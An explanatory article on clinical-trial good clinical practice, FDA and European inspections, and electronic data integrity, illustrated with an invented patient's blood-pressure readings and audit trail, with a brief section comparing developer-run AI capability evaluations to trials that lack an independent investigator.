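# Inspections and data integrity enforcement in clinical trials, and whether AI developers' evaluations could be inspected the same way

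## What is good clinical practice, and who answers for a trial's data?

Good clinical practice (GCP) is the international standard for designing, running, recording and reporting trials of medicines in people. It aims to protect the people who take part and to make the results reliable enough for a regulator to decide whether a drug may go on sale. The current version, E6(R3), appears in the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026). Regulators in Europe, the United States, Japan and elsewhere share the standard so that each can accept data from trials run in the others' territories.

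The standard exists because the company that gains from a good trial result also produces the evidence for it. Before a company can sell a drug, it must show that the drug is safe and works, and it does so with trials that it plans, pays for and reports itself. Regulators do not normally repeat those trials. In the United States, as Rodwin describes the law, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on the data that the company submits, and rules on research methods, record keeping and reporting counter the risk of fraud and unreliable research. Such rules help only if somebody can find out whether people followed them, and that depends on who wrote down what, who kept the records and who has to answer for them.

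### One reading, from the clinic to the regulator

Anna Keller, an invented trial participant, is 58 and has high blood pressure. A drug company has developed a new tablet for her condition. The company is the trial's sponsor, so it starts the trial, arranges the funding and is responsible for the trial as a whole. It has written a protocol, the document that sets out the trial's aims, design, methods and statistics. Under this protocol, only people whose systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) is 150 or more can join.

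Large trials run at dozens or hundreds of sites, according to *FDA Should Evaluate Its Efforts to Recruit and Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress. Each site has a clinical investigator, generally a physician, who runs the trial there. (FDA documents also call the agency's own inspectors "investigators".) Anna's investigator is her cardiologist, Dr Brandt. Dr Brandt has signed the protocol and may depart from it only to protect a participant from an immediate hazard. The sponsor has hired a contract research organization (CRO), a firm that takes over some or all of a sponsor's trial duties. In this trial, the CRO runs the database and sends people to the sites.

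An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the US, must approve the protocol and the consent form before anyone can enrol. The guideline recommends at least five members, including one whose main interest is outside the medical sciences and one from outside the institution. Only members independent of both the investigator and the sponsor may vote. Anna then reads and signs the consent form, which should include a statement that the sponsor's representatives and government inspectors may look at her medical records. One basic check on a trial is to compare what the sponsor received with what the clinic wrote down, and the checker needs her chart to do that.

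At the first visit a nurse measures Anna's blood pressure at 152 over 94 and writes it in the chart. This first record of the observation is called source data. A coordinator at the clinic copies the numbers into the case report form, now usually electronic, which the site uses to send each participant's data to the sponsor. The form carries a code instead of Anna's name, and Dr Brandt can trace the code back to her. The data then goes into the CRO's database. Statisticians compare the fall in blood pressure among people on the tablet with the fall among people on a placebo. The sponsor writes up the result in a clinical study report and includes the report in the marketing application, which asks for permission to sell the drug. The FDA's reviewer sees a row of figures under a code, or just an average that includes Anna's data, and can't tell from either whether a nurse actually measured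 anyone's blood pressure.

Suppose the true reading was 146, so that Anna did not qualify. If the chart has 146 and the form has 152, anyone who compares them will find the discrepancy, but not if the nurse also wrote 152 in the chart. The motive need not be money. In *Compliance Challenges for Clinical Research Sites*, Weinman, Peloquin and DeLalio reviewed 42 warning letters (formal notices of violations) that the FDA sent to sponsors and investigators after inspections between 2019 and 2024. The most common charge, in 25 of the letters, was failure to run the study according to plan, often because investigators had enrolled people who did not meet the entry criteria. One reason given in the article is that clinic staff were eager to get the drug for patients who did not qualify. Warning letters go to the worst cases, so the count does not show how common the problem is across all sites.

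A nurse, a coordinator, a CRO and a drug company all handle the reading before it reaches the regulator. Under the guideline, Dr Brandt is responsible for the chart and for the accuracy of the form. The sponsor is responsible for the trial as a whole, including the CRO's work. Either may delegate tasks but remains responsible for them. The sponsor also keeps any task that its contract with the CRO does not expressly transfer, and it must oversee whatever the CRO subcontracts. If the sponsor recommends a firm to help Dr Brandt with her duties, she is still responsible for what that firm does.

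The FDA appears to enforce this. Weinman and colleagues report that the agency was not satisfied when recipients of its letters blamed a CRO or another third party. In one case from November 2024, an outside vendor had deleted electronic outcome data for every participant in a trial of a rare-disease drug in children. The company had not approved the deletion and could not recover some of the data. The FDA still sent the company a warning letter, and the trial's deficiencies delayed any approval of the drug.

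Custody of the records is split along similar lines. The investigator or her institution, not the sponsor, should control the essential records that the site generates. A sponsor that wanted to improve Anna's reading could alter its own database, but the reading in the chart at Dr Brandt's clinic would still be 146. This is arguably the most useful feature of the arrangement, and it requires almost nothing extra, since clinics keep charts anyway. This protection is weaker when one physician both starts and runs a trial. Such a physician, called a sponsor-investigator in the guideline, has the duties of both roles.

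### Monitoring, audit and inspection

These three words are nearly interchangeable in everyday speech, but in GCP they differ mainly in who does the checking and for whom.

Monitoring is the sponsor's check on its sites while the trial runs. Somebody from the CRO might visit Dr Brandt's clinic, or read its charts over a secure connection, to confirm that Anna signed her consent form before she took part and to compare a sample of entries in the case report form with the source. Monitors must not be involved in the clinical conduct of the trial at the site they check. They can also work centrally, checking the pooled data from all sites for missing values, outliers and numbers that vary too little. Real blood pressures vary irregularly, so monitors should visit a site whose patients all improve by about the same amount.

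An audit is a separate examination of whether the sponsor's procedures are good enough to ensure compliance. The sponsor appoints the auditors, but they must be independent of the trial they examine. Under the guideline, regulators should not routinely ask for audit reports, though they may if they suspect serious breaches. This rule is meant to preserve the independence and value of auditing, presumably because auditors write more frankly when they don't expect a regulator to read their reports.

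An inspection is a regulator's official review of a trial's documents, facilities and records at the clinic, the sponsor or the CRO. FDA's *Processes and Practices Applicable to Bioresearch Monitoring Inspections* (2025) gives the purpose as assessing the quality and integrity of the data and protecting participants, and cites the agency's statutory power to see and copy records. According to GAO, the FDA typically inspects a single clinical investigator and one study, so an inspector at Anna's hospital would examine how Dr Brandt ran the tablet trial, not the rest of the hospital.

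A sponsor has good reason to take monitoring and audit seriously, because a careless or dishonest site can spoil an application that took years of work. But these checks protect the sponsor from its sites much more than they protect the public from the sponsor, which appoints the monitors and auditors, decides how much they look at and reads their reports first. The ethics board is independent, but its job is to protect participants, and it reviews protocols and consent forms rather than comparing charts with data as an inspector would. Inspection is therefore the only check on the data by people the sponsor does not choose. Sponsors do help pay for the system, however. GAO notes that user fees from drug companies fund part of the FDA's review of marketing applications.

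### Where the rules came from

Before 1962, a company in the United States could test a drug on people without telling the FDA. The William Merrell Company did this on a large scale, distributing over two million tablets of thalidomide for "investigational use" while it waited for approval. The drug, a sedative, turned out to cause severe birth defects. According to an FDA history, the agency never approved Merrell's brand, Kevadon, because a medical officer named Frances Kelsey judged the safety data insufficient and resisted pressure from the firm. In 1962 Congress amended the law to require companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, give the FDA full details of their trials in people, and make sure participants gave informed consent.

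Regulations of 1963 gave sponsors the primary responsibility for monitoring their investigators, but for most of a decade the FDA did little to check whether they did. GAO (1976) counted about 40 inspections before 1972, all of investigators the agency already suspected of wrongdoing. Between July 1972 and June 1974 the FDA carried out a special survey of 15 sponsors and 155 of their investigators, and in 1974 it inspected another 83 investigators at GAO's request. Most of the investigators were not fully complying with the rules, and the sponsors were not monitoring them adequately.

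"Not fully complying" can cover anything from a missing signature to an invented patient. GAO's firmest numbers are on consent: 67 of 172 clinical investigators (39 percent) had broken the consent rules, as had 26 of 52 sponsor-investigators (50 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Since 1962 the FDA had referred four cases to the Department of Justice, which prosecuted two investigators for submitting fraudulent data. The FDA inspected so few sites that it could hardly have found much of the fraud, so the number of prosecutions is a poor guide to how much there was. The survey does show fairly clearly that making sponsors responsible for monitoring was not enough to ensure that they did it.

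The department that oversaw the FDA did not dispute the findings, but it pointed out that more effort on trials would mean less on something else. U.S. Senate's *Preclinical and Clinical Testing by the Pharmaceutical Industry, 1977* (1977) records the evidence a subcommittee took on the matter in March 1977. That same year, the FDA set up its Bioresearch Monitoring program (BIMO), under which it still inspects research. FDA's *HFP Bioresearch Monitoring Program* traces BIMO to the 1972–74 survey, after which Congress told the agency to build one scheme for all the products it regulates.

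The international guideline, E6, came two decades later from the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). ICH's six founding members were the drug regulators of the United States, the European Union and Japan, and an industry association from each. The drug industry therefore helped write the standard that regulators apply to it, though the regulatory members give the final endorsement. ICH approved E6 in May 1996, extended it in 2016 with a second version, E6(R2), and endorsed the third, E6(R3), in January 2025.

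E6(R3) consists of a short set of principles and two annexes that apply them. AMWA Northern California's *Beyond Compliance*, a medical writers' newsletter, highlights two changes from the second version: more attention to digital technology and a more proactive approach to risk. In practice, being proactive about risk means that the sponsor works out in advance which data the result depends on (in Anna's trial, the blood pressures and the entry criteria) and concentrates its checks there. This is sensible, and probably better than having a monitor check every box on every form with equal care. But the sponsor judges where the risks lie and how much monitoring they require, and the guideline allows it to rely on central monitoring alone, without visiting the site.

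In the EU, the principles and Annex 1 took effect on 23 July 2025. Annex 2, which covers areas such as data from routine care and remote data collection, takes effect on 15 January 2027. The FDA published the principles and Annex 1 as final guidance on 9 September 2025, when Annex 2 was still a draft. According to the Federal Register notice (2025), which sets no separate effective date, the guidance binds neither the FDA nor the public. Bieze (2025), in *FDA Publishes ICH E6(R3)*, likewise tells people who run trials that the guidance describes what the FDA expects, while the enforceable duties are in US statutes and regulations.

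### Who inspects

The FDA uses its own inspectors and sends them abroad when foreign data matter to its decision. In the EU, the inspectors work for national authorities, and the European Medicines Agency coordinates their work for the medicines it assesses. The United Kingdom has a separate inspectorate within the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). One clinic may have to deal with several of these regulators, and under the guideline the sponsor's agreement with each site should allow inspection by both domestic and foreign regulators.

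### The counterpart in AI

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. The evaluations that matter most here test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping somebody make a biological weapon. The model's score on one task is the closest equivalent to Anna's reading. Often the developer chooses the tasks, runs the model on them, keeps the records and reports the scores, so it acts as both sponsor and investigator. GCP reserves the term "sponsor-investigator" for individuals, so it doesn't apply to a company. When a developer fills both roles, there may be no separate investigator who keeps the original scores, as Dr Brandt keeps Anna's original reading in her own files.

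## What does an inspector do, step by step?

When the FDA inspects a clinical investigator, its inspector goes to the clinic, reads the records of a trial and compares them with what the sponsor submitted. The inspector notes any differences and takes copies as evidence. Staff at the FDA's drug center then decide whether anyone broke a rule and how serious any violation was.

Suppose Dr Brandt's clinic is in the United States, and the FDA has picked it for inspection while reviewing the application for Anna Keller's blood-pressure tablet. The trial has 600 participants, half on the tablet and half on placebo, and 40 of them are Dr Brandt's patients.

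### The right to see the records

The inspector's authority comes from section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the main US drug law. In 2022 Congress added section 704(a)(5), which covers research inspections. The FDA had been inspecting trials for decades, and it treats the addition as a clarification of its existing powers. Its regulations already required investigators to let officials see, copy and verify trial records, and the FDA had reminded them of this in 2010.

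According to the FDA's summary of the paragraph in its December 2025 guidance, inspectors may visit the establishments that a sponsor uses to develop a marketing application, and those that conduct a related study. That covers Dr Brandt, the sponsor and the CRO, who must all give inspectors access to information on the conduct, results and analysis of the study, including all paper and electronic records. They must also give access to the electronic systems that hold, analyze, process or transfer the information, and to the relevant facilities and equipment. Access to the systems is useful because a printout of Anna's blood pressures shows only the current values, while the database may also show that somebody changed one of them a week before the analysis.

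Inspections must take place at reasonable times, within reasonable limits and in a reasonable manner. Existing safeguards for trade secrets and confidential commercial information still apply, but they restrict what the FDA may disclose to others, so a company generally can't use them to keep records from the inspector. Refusing entry or access violates the drug law. The FDA can also ask for records before or instead of a visit and check them remotely, but it does not count that as an inspection.

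The guidance is not binding, and most of the practical detail is in the FDA's public instructions to its own staff. Inspectors follow compliance program 7348.811 for clinical investigators (one edition is FDA's *Clinical Investigators and Sponsor-Investigators*, 2008) and program 7348.810 for sponsors and CROs (FDA's *Sponsors and Contract Research Organizations*, 2021).

### Assignment and arrival

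The drug center generally starts planning inspections early in its review of an application, according to *FDA finalizes BIMO electronic submission guidance*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. Center staff choose the sites and write an assignment memo for the inspector. FDA's *Part II*, the chapter of program 7348.811 on assignments, lists what the memo should contain, including the purpose of the visit, any specific concerns and the date the report is due. The memo comes with background material such as the protocol and tables of data, so Dr Brandt's inspector can arrive knowing what the sponsor told the FDA about each of her patients.

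The memo may also include a sampling plan, which sets how many participants' records the inspector should read and how to select them. The plan aims for a high probability of detecting any problems at the site, but a sample is much more likely to catch a repeated problem than a single bad record. If four of Dr Brandt's 40 patients have a false reading and the inspector picks 15 charts at random, the chance of drawing at least one of the four is about 86 percent. If only one patient has a false reading, the chance falls to 37.5 percent.

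The inspector usually announces the visit a few days ahead. On arrival, the inspector shows credentials and hands over Form 482, the notice of inspection. Abroad, FDA inspectors show credentials but issue no notice. A subject expert from the center sometimes joins the inspector. At the opening meeting, the inspector and the clinic settle which studies, how many participants and which data the inspection will cover, and how the clinic will supply copies.

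The inspector then interviews the investigator. *Clinical Investigator Site Inspections* (Coquia, 2023), an FDA talk for people who run trials, lists the usual topics: how the sponsor selected the investigator, how she recruited participants, what went seriously wrong and what other studies she has conducted. The inspector also tours the exam rooms, the laboratory space and the area where the clinic stores the trial drug. The interview and tour give the inspector an account to check against the documents, though they don't prove much by themselves. For example, if Dr Brandt says that one nurse took all the blood pressures, the clinic's log of delegated tasks should show the same.

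### Reading the records

Most of the remaining work is reading records. The inspector checks that the ethics board had approved the consent form and that each participant signed it before their first trial procedure. The inspector then looks in each participant's chart for evidence that they met each entry criterion. Anna needed a systolic pressure of at least 150, so her chart should contain a reading that high, dated before she joined.

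The inspector also checks the drug accountability records, which should show every bottle the clinic received, gave out, got back or destroyed. If the clinic received 60 bottles, gave out 52 and returned five unused, three are missing. These records also provide an indirect check on the rest of the data. If a patient has a full set of blood pressure readings but no record of receiving a bottle, the discrepancy needs explaining.

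The inspector also looks for unreported side effects. Suppose Anna told the nurse that she had fainted, and the nurse wrote it in the progress notes. If the sponsor's table doesn't list the fainting for her, somebody failed to report it or to pass the report on.

In program 7348.811, the FDA instructs its staff to compare the submitted data with the source documents at the site when an inspection supports a marketing application. Coquia names four kinds of data to compare: the primary endpoint (the main result that determines whether the trial succeeds), adverse events, departures from the protocol and laboratory results.

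### A blood pressure that doesn't match

The primary endpoint in Anna's trial is the fall in systolic pressure over 12 weeks. She started at 152. The sponsor's table lists 131 for week 12, a fall of 21 points, but her clinic chart lists 141, a fall of 11.

The inspector can conclude immediately that the submitted value does not match the source, and copies both records. The inspector then tries to find out where the number changed. If the clinic's copy of the case report form has 141, the number changed after the clinic sent the data, so the inspector checks the CRO's database next. If the form has 131, the coordinator may have entered it wrongly, or someone may have altered it later. The database should show which, if it kept a history of changes.

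There may be an innocent explanation. A coordinator might have misread a 4 as a 3. Or the protocol might call for two readings and count only the second, and the nurse might have written the second on a separate worksheet. The inspector asks whether this happened and looks for the worksheet.

The other charts matter more than any explanation of this one. A single wrong value out of 40 looks like a slip. Suppose instead that 12 values are wrong, and all 12 make the patient look better than the chart does. If honest slips are equally likely to go either way, the chance that 12 of them would all go in this direction is 1 in 4,096. The inspector would then have good evidence of something other than carelessness, but still wouldn't know who did it or why.

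It also matters whether the changes were made before or after the data left the clinic. In a blinded trial, nobody at the clinic should know who is taking the tablet and who is taking the placebo. A coordinator who improved everyone's readings by the same amount would leave the difference between the two groups unchanged, but somebody with access to the treatment codes could improve only the tablet group's readings.

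The inspector cannot tell what Anna's blood pressure really was, since the nurse could have invented the 141. The inspector also cannot say whether the tablet works. In its program for sponsor inspections, the FDA explicitly excludes scientific evaluation of a study's results from the inspector's task. An error of 10 points in one of the 300 people on the tablet changes that group's average by about 0.03 points. Even if Dr Brandt has 20 patients on the tablet and all their readings are 10 points too low, the average changes by less than 0.7 points. The FDA's reviewers can repeat the analysis without her clinic's data to see whether the result holds. They are probably more worried that the same thing happened at clinics nobody visited.

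Under the same program, an inspector who suspects deliberate falsification reports it to their supervisor and the center, who consider whether to refer it for criminal investigation.

### From Form 483 to a final classification

At a closing meeting the inspector goes through the findings with Dr Brandt and, if appropriate, gives her a Form 483, which lists what the inspector observed. For Anna, the inspector might write only that her week-12 systolic pressure was 131 in the submitted data and 141 in the chart. Anantha (2024), in *Clinical Investigator Inspection Readiness*, another FDA training talk, stresses that the items are possible deviations from the regulations. The center decides whether each one is a violation and, if so, what it means for the data and the participants.

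The list on Form 483 is often incomplete. In sponsor inspections, the inspector writes significant deviations on the form but covers lesser ones only at the meeting and in the report. A site that received no Form 483 may still have had problems. It may also turn out that a site with a long form broke no rule.

Dr Brandt does not have to reply, but it would be wise to. If a written response arrives within 15 business days, the FDA generally considers it before taking further action. The agency recommends answering each observation separately, with reasons for any disagreement, a plan and timetable for corrections, and supporting documents. If Dr Brandt can find the missing worksheet, she can send it with her reply.

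Meanwhile the inspector writes the establishment inspection report, a detailed account of the visit with copies of the evidence attached. The inspection office may recommend a classification, but the center decides after reviewing the report and any response. There are three classes, and the examples here are guesses at how the center might treat Dr Brandt's case.

| Class | Meaning | Possible case at Dr Brandt's clinic |
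|---|---|---|
| No action indicated (NAI) | The inspector found nothing objectionable, or nothing serious enough to justify further action | One copying slip |
| Voluntary action indicated (VAI) | The inspector found objectionable conditions, but they fall below the threshold for regulatory action | Several unexplained mismatches, in both directions, with little effect on the result |
| Official action indicated (OAI) | The inspector found objectionable conditions, and FDA staff recommend regulatory action | Twelve altered endpoint readings, all favorable |

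Under the sponsor program, an inspection is classified as Official Action Indicated (OAI) only if the scope, severity or pattern of violations supports a finding of unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to participants, serious compromise of their rights, welfare or safety, or compromised data integrity or reliability. The consequences range from a letter to disqualification or prosecution.

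An inspection can be classified as OAI even if nobody was dishonest. Anantha describes a trial in which children received roughly ten times the maximum daily dose. The investigator promptly corrected the doses, confirmed that no child had suffered an adverse event, and pointed out that the sponsor's electronic dispensing system lacked safeguards against such errors. The FDA still sent a warning letter, saying the investigator's reply gave too little detail to show that the new procedures would prevent the error from happening again.

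Anantha's other case comes from a trial that measured depression with a rating scale. The rater was supposed to have no access to safety data, since side effects can reveal who is on the drug. But the rater had access to some of it, such as blood pressure and heart rate, and had performed a physical examination. The rater may have scored patients honestly, but the FDA could no longer be confident that knowledge of the treatment had not influenced the scores.

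The FDA publishes the final classification, and the clinic gets a copy of the report once the agency closes the inspection. An NAI is good news for Dr Brandt, but it covers only the records the inspector read, not the other charts or the trial as a whole.

### At the sponsor or the CRO

The clinic has Anna's chart, so an inspector at the sponsor's offices can't see it and mainly checks how the sponsor supervised the clinics and what happened to their data after the sponsor received it. A weakness in either can affect every clinic in the trial.

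Under program 7348.810, the inspector first finds out who was responsible for what, including who could approve the datasets behind the study report. Where the sponsor handed duties to a CRO, the inspector obtains the contract and checks whether the sponsor told the FDA of the transfer. The CRO is open to the same regulatory action as a sponsor if it fails in a duty it took on, and the center decides whether to inspect it separately. (In trials of medical devices the sponsor answers for the CRO's failures, because the device regulations do not provide for such transfers.)

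The inspector then turns to the sites, asking for a list of all clinical investigators, including any the sponsor removed and why, and checking how the sponsor chose them and whether they were qualified. If an investigator broke the protocol, the sponsor should have promptly brought them back into compliance or removed them from the trial. The inspector also compares the monitoring plan with the reports of actual visits. If the plan required monitors to check every endpoint reading at Dr Brandt's clinic, their reports should show whether they caught the 131. In line with the GCP guideline, the inspector normally confirms that the sponsor's audits took place but does not ask for the audit reports.

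The inspector checks whether the sponsor reported safety problems on time by comparing the dates on reports from the clinics with the dates on which the sponsor informed the FDA and the other investigators. For most drug trials, the sponsor must tell the FDA of a potential serious risk within 15 calendar days of deciding that the information qualifies for reporting. For an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, the sponsor has seven days from first receiving the information.

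The inspector also follows the data from the first record to the study report, concentrating on the data that matter most, such as the primary endpoint. For a sample of corrections, the inspector asks who requested, authorized and made each one, when, and why. The inspector also checks whether anyone outside the clinic could change the original entries. Sponsors normally lock the database before the final analysis, so the inspector checks whether anyone unlocked it afterwards and what they changed. The inspector would expect these checks to show whether Anna's 141 was changed to 131 at the CRO.

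The inspector also checks the public registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, to see when the sponsor registered the trial, when the first participant enrolled, and whether the sponsor has submitted any results that are due.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

European inspectors do much the same work at the clinic and the sponsor but report it differently. When the European Medicines Agency is assessing a medicine, its scientific committee can request an inspection, and the national inspectors tell the committee whether it can rely on the data.

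Inspectors grade each finding separately. A critical finding adversely affects participants' rights, safety or well-being, or the quality and integrity of the data. A major finding might do so, and a minor one would not be expected to. Numerous minor findings can add up to a major one. The UK's MHRA also uses "critical" and "major", but calls the lowest grade "other".

The FDA assigns one of its three classes to the inspection as a whole and doesn't grade the individual observations on a Form 483. If Dr Brandt received a form with ten observations, she would have to work out for herself which of them might lead to an OAI. European inspectors grade each finding, and would probably grade a single copying error as minor and a dozen favorable alterations as critical. Their grades are based on how much harm a problem could do, while the FDA's classes indicate what the regulator intends to do about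 the problems. A "major" finding therefore has no exact equivalent among the FDA's classes, and counts of critical findings in Europe can't be directly compared with counts of OAIs in the United States.

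## What makes a trial record checkable?

When Dr Brandt's inspector finds 141 in Anna's chart and 131 in the sponsor's table, the inspector needs to find out who changed the number and when. That is possible only if the clinic, the CRO and the sponsor kept the name of whoever recorded the number, the time, and any earlier value, along with the number itself.

Inspectors sum up these needs in the acronym ALCOA, which stands for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. Regulators later added complete, consistent, enduring and available (ALCOA+), and then traceable (ALCOA++). The requirements in the table follow the European Medicines Agency's (EMA's) *Guideline on computerised systems and electronic data in clinical trials* (2023), written by a working group of European inspectors, but the failures are invented examples.

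| Criterion | What it requires | A failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies the person or system that produced the value | Three nurses take readings, and nobody knows which of them took Anna's |
| Legible | A reviewer can read the value in its context, and can fully reverse any encryption or coding | The clinic encrypts its old files and loses the key |
| Contemporaneous | Someone, or some device, records the value at the time of the observation | A coordinator fills in a month of readings from memory |
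| Original | The first record survives, or a certified copy of it | The nurse writes 146 on a slip, copies it into the chart as 152 and throws the slip away |
| Accurate | The value represents the observation, and transfers between systems preserve it | Software swaps the two blood pressure numbers during a transfer |
| Complete | The record has everything needed to reconstruct the event | The nurse takes three readings and keeps one |
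| Consistent | Definitions and procedures stay the same, and checks catch contradictions | One clinic measures patients sitting down, another standing up |
| Enduring | The record stays intact for the whole retention period | The CRO goes out of business and nobody saves its server |
| Available when needed | Reviewers can readily get at the record | Only a former supplier can open the files |
| Traceable | Changes leave the earlier value visible, with an explanation if necessary | Somebody types 131 over 141 |

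The criteria overlap. A clinic that throws away the slip has a record that is neither original nor complete, and an inspector could cite either failing. Inspectors can judge nine of the ten criteria largely from the records and the systems that hold them. Accuracy is different, because whether Anna's blood pressure was really 152 depends on what happened in the exam room.

Missing names and numbers can make a whole set of results impossible to investigate. In September 2025 the FDA inspected a contract laboratory in Illinois that tests manufactured drugs for microbes. The agency's warning letter, *Microbiological Testing & Consulting, LLC* (2026), reports that the laboratory routinely failed to record who had performed a test, on which equipment, with which batch of growth medium and at what temperature. If one analyst or one incubator had been producing wrong results, nobody could have worked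 out which customers had received them.

What counts as original can also be unclear. Suppose Dr Brandt's clinic has an automatic cuff that takes three readings and transmits only the average. EMA accepts that a system can't always keep unprocessed data, and treats the first obtainable permanent data as the source. The average then counts as Anna's source data if averaging is integral to how the device works and somebody can test that it averages correctly. An inspector can't check the average against the three readings.

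Completeness sometimes takes priority over privacy. EU data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data deleted, but trial participants don't have that right for their trial data, because deletions would bias the safety results. If Anna could erase her record after fainting, the tablet would look safer than it is.

### What an audit trail holds

On its own, the number 131 could be a blood pressure, a heart rate or a weight in pounds. Metadata supply the context, such as the variable's name, the unit, the time and the user. EMA regards metadata as part of the original record and warns that losing them may make the data unusable. A sponsor that archives only its final numbers in a spreadsheet may therefore be unable to defend them.

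The audit trail is the part of the metadata that records a value's history. Whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a value, the computer adds a line with the user, the date and time, the old and new values and, if the system prompts for one, a reason. A separate event log records how people used the system, including log-ins and alerts. An inspector may want both, because the event log can show whether a coordinator was logged in when a reading was entered under her name.

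Under the EMA guideline, the metadata should include both the time of the observation and the time the system stored it. A short gap is normal, since a nurse may write a reading on paper and type it up that afternoon. The system should capture dates and times automatically and take them from an external standard. Otherwise a user could set the computer's clock back so that a reading entered in August appears to have been entered in March.

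### The rules for electronic records

In the United States, the main rule is 21 CFR Part 11, a federal regulation that took effect in 1997. It sets the conditions under which the FDA accepts electronic records and signatures in place of paper records and handwritten signatures. Organizations must validate their systems, limit access to authorized people, and keep secure, time-stamped audit trails in which new entries don't obscure old ones. Each electronic signature must belong to one person, and no two people may have the same combination of user name and password. In 2003 the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing several of these provisions, including the one on audit trails, but the trial regulations still require investigators to keep adequate and accurate records.

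E6(R3) covers similar points in its section on data governance, which applies to both sponsors and investigators. It says that nobody should switch off an audit trail, or edit one except in rare cases, such as removing a patient's name entered by mistake. Any such edit should be recorded, along with the reason for it.

The simplest requirement is probably that each person should have their own user account, with no more access than their job requires. A coordinator, for example, needs to enter blood pressures but doesn't need to delete them. The FDA enforces a similar rule in drug factories. RAPS's *FDA warns drugmakers for GMP and BIMO violations records refusal* describes a company whose computer controls did not ensure that only authorized staff changed its master production records.

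Validation means testing and documenting that a system meets its specification, from its design until its retirement. Even a perfectly kept audit trail is of little use if the software changes 141 to 114. The sponsor is responsible for validation even if a vendor did the testing. According to EMA, the sponsor may rely on the vendor's documents if it has assessed the vendor's work as adequate, but it may still have to run further tests itself.

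The investigator's control over her site's records should extend to the site's data in the trial database, even though the sponsor usually pays for the database and a CRO often runs it. Under E6(R3) the sponsor must not have exclusive control of the data, and it should not change an investigator's entries unless the change is justified, agreed with the investigator in advance and documented. This matters most where there is no paper chart. If Anna reported her dizziness on a phone app, her answers would go straight to a vendor's server, and Dr Brandt would have no copy of her own to compare with the sponsor's. The Danish Medicines Agency's *Common deviations related to data-handling, etc. in investigator-initiated trials* adds that the investigator must keep control and access after a contractor shuts the database down. The data and metadata must then be available as certified copies, which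 someone has verified against the original.

Retention periods differ widely. PQE Group's *EMA publishes guideline on computerized systems and electronic data in clinical trials*, a consultancy's summary, gives 25 years for the EU. FDA regulations require investigators to keep their records for two years after the agency approves the drug for the use they studied or, if there is no approval, until two years after the study stops and the FDA is notified. If a suspicion arises five years after approval, an American clinic may therefore have already discarded its charts, unless the sponsor's contract required it to keep them longer. EMA also expects information that began in dynamic form, such as a table that users can search and sort, to stay in that form, so a PDF of the final database is not enough.

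The history also has to continue past the database, because the figure in the study report is calculated in several steps from the measurement on Anna's arm. Wydner, a consultant who used to work at the FDA, argues in *Understanding And Preserving Data Flow Integrity In AI-Assisted Clinical Trials* that sponsors should be able to show how they transferred, transformed and summarized the data at every step, and which vendors and AI tools handled it. Wydner warns that sponsors who can't do this may fail to demonstrate adequate oversight even if the source data still exist.

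### A change on the night before the lock

The FDA instructs its inspectors on read-only access to electronic databases, which lets them view a trial's records but not change them. Suppose an inspector looks up Anna's week-12 systolic pressure in the CRO's database and finds these lines, with times in US Eastern.

| System time | User | Action | Date typed by user | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
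| 14 Mar 2025, 10:43 | Coordinator, Dr Brandt's clinic | Enters 141 | 14 Mar 2025 | First entry |
| 21 Mar 2025, 15:10 | Monitor, CRO | Marks 141 as matching the chart | 21 Mar 2025 | Routine check |
| 2 Jun 2025, 09:05 | Dr Brandt | Signs the week-12 form | 2 Jun 2025 | Investigator's approval |
| 18 Aug 2025, 22:51 | Data manager, CRO | Changes 141 to 131 | 14 Mar 2025 | Copying error |
| 18 Aug 2025, 22:51 | System | Marks Dr Brandt's signature as invalid | None | Change after signature |
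| 19 Aug 2025, 08:00 | Database administrator, CRO | Locks the database | 19 Aug 2025 | Final analysis |

Everything was in order until June. The coordinator entered the reading on the day of the visit, the monitor compared it with the chart a week later, and Dr Brandt signed the form.

The data manager then dated the correction 14 March, but the system stamped it 18 August, 157 days later and about nine hours before the CRO locked the database. On a paper form, the inspector might have seen only the handwritten date and assumed the nurse had corrected her own mistake during the visit.

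The reason given is doubtful too, because the chart says 141. If the coordinator had miscopied it, the chart would say 131, and the monitor should have noticed the difference in March. The data manager had never seen Anna, so the inspector would ask who requested the change and whether Dr Brandt had agreed to it. EMA expects an electronic signature to become visibly invalid when anyone changes the signed record, and Dr Brandt never signed the form again, perhaps because nobody told her about the change.

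There could still be an innocent explanation. The clinic might have sent the CRO a correction sheet dated 14 March, which the data manager found while clearing a backlog before the lock. He would have entered the date from the sheet in good faith. But in that case the sheet should exist, and someone would have to explain why it contradicts the chart.

Next, the inspector would list every endpoint reading that anyone at the CRO changed after an investigator had signed it. One altered reading hardly affects the trial's result, but if the data manager lowered 60 of the tablet group's 300 readings by 10 points each, the group's average would fall by 2 points. The inspector would find all 60 changes quickly by searching the audit trail, but would have to visit many clinics to find them from paper charts.

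### What an audit trail misses

An audit trail shows what happened to a record after somebody created it. If a nurse invents a reading and types it in during the visit, the audit trail will show a single entry, made on time and never corrected. It may well look tidier than the trail from an honest clinic where people fix their typing errors.

The user name in an audit trail identifies an account, not a person. If everyone at the clinic knows the coordinator's password, her name on an entry is weak evidence that she made it. An inspector might discover the sharing if other records show that she was on leave while the account was active. An administrator who can edit the database directly is a more serious problem. That person may be able to change a value without adding a line to the audit trail, or change the audit trail itself, unless the system makes such tampering visible. The security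 measures in the EMA guideline include protection against such unauthorized changes.

Staff can also take measurements outside the system and enter only the ones they like. Suppose Anna needs a systolic pressure of at least 150 to join the trial. Her average is 146, and single readings vary independently around it in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points. One reading has about a 31 percent chance of qualifying, and the chance that at least one of three qualifies is about 67 percent. If the nurse stops at the first qualifying reading and enters only that one, the entry is genuine, prompt and unaltered, but Anna has joined the trial because of a selected reading.

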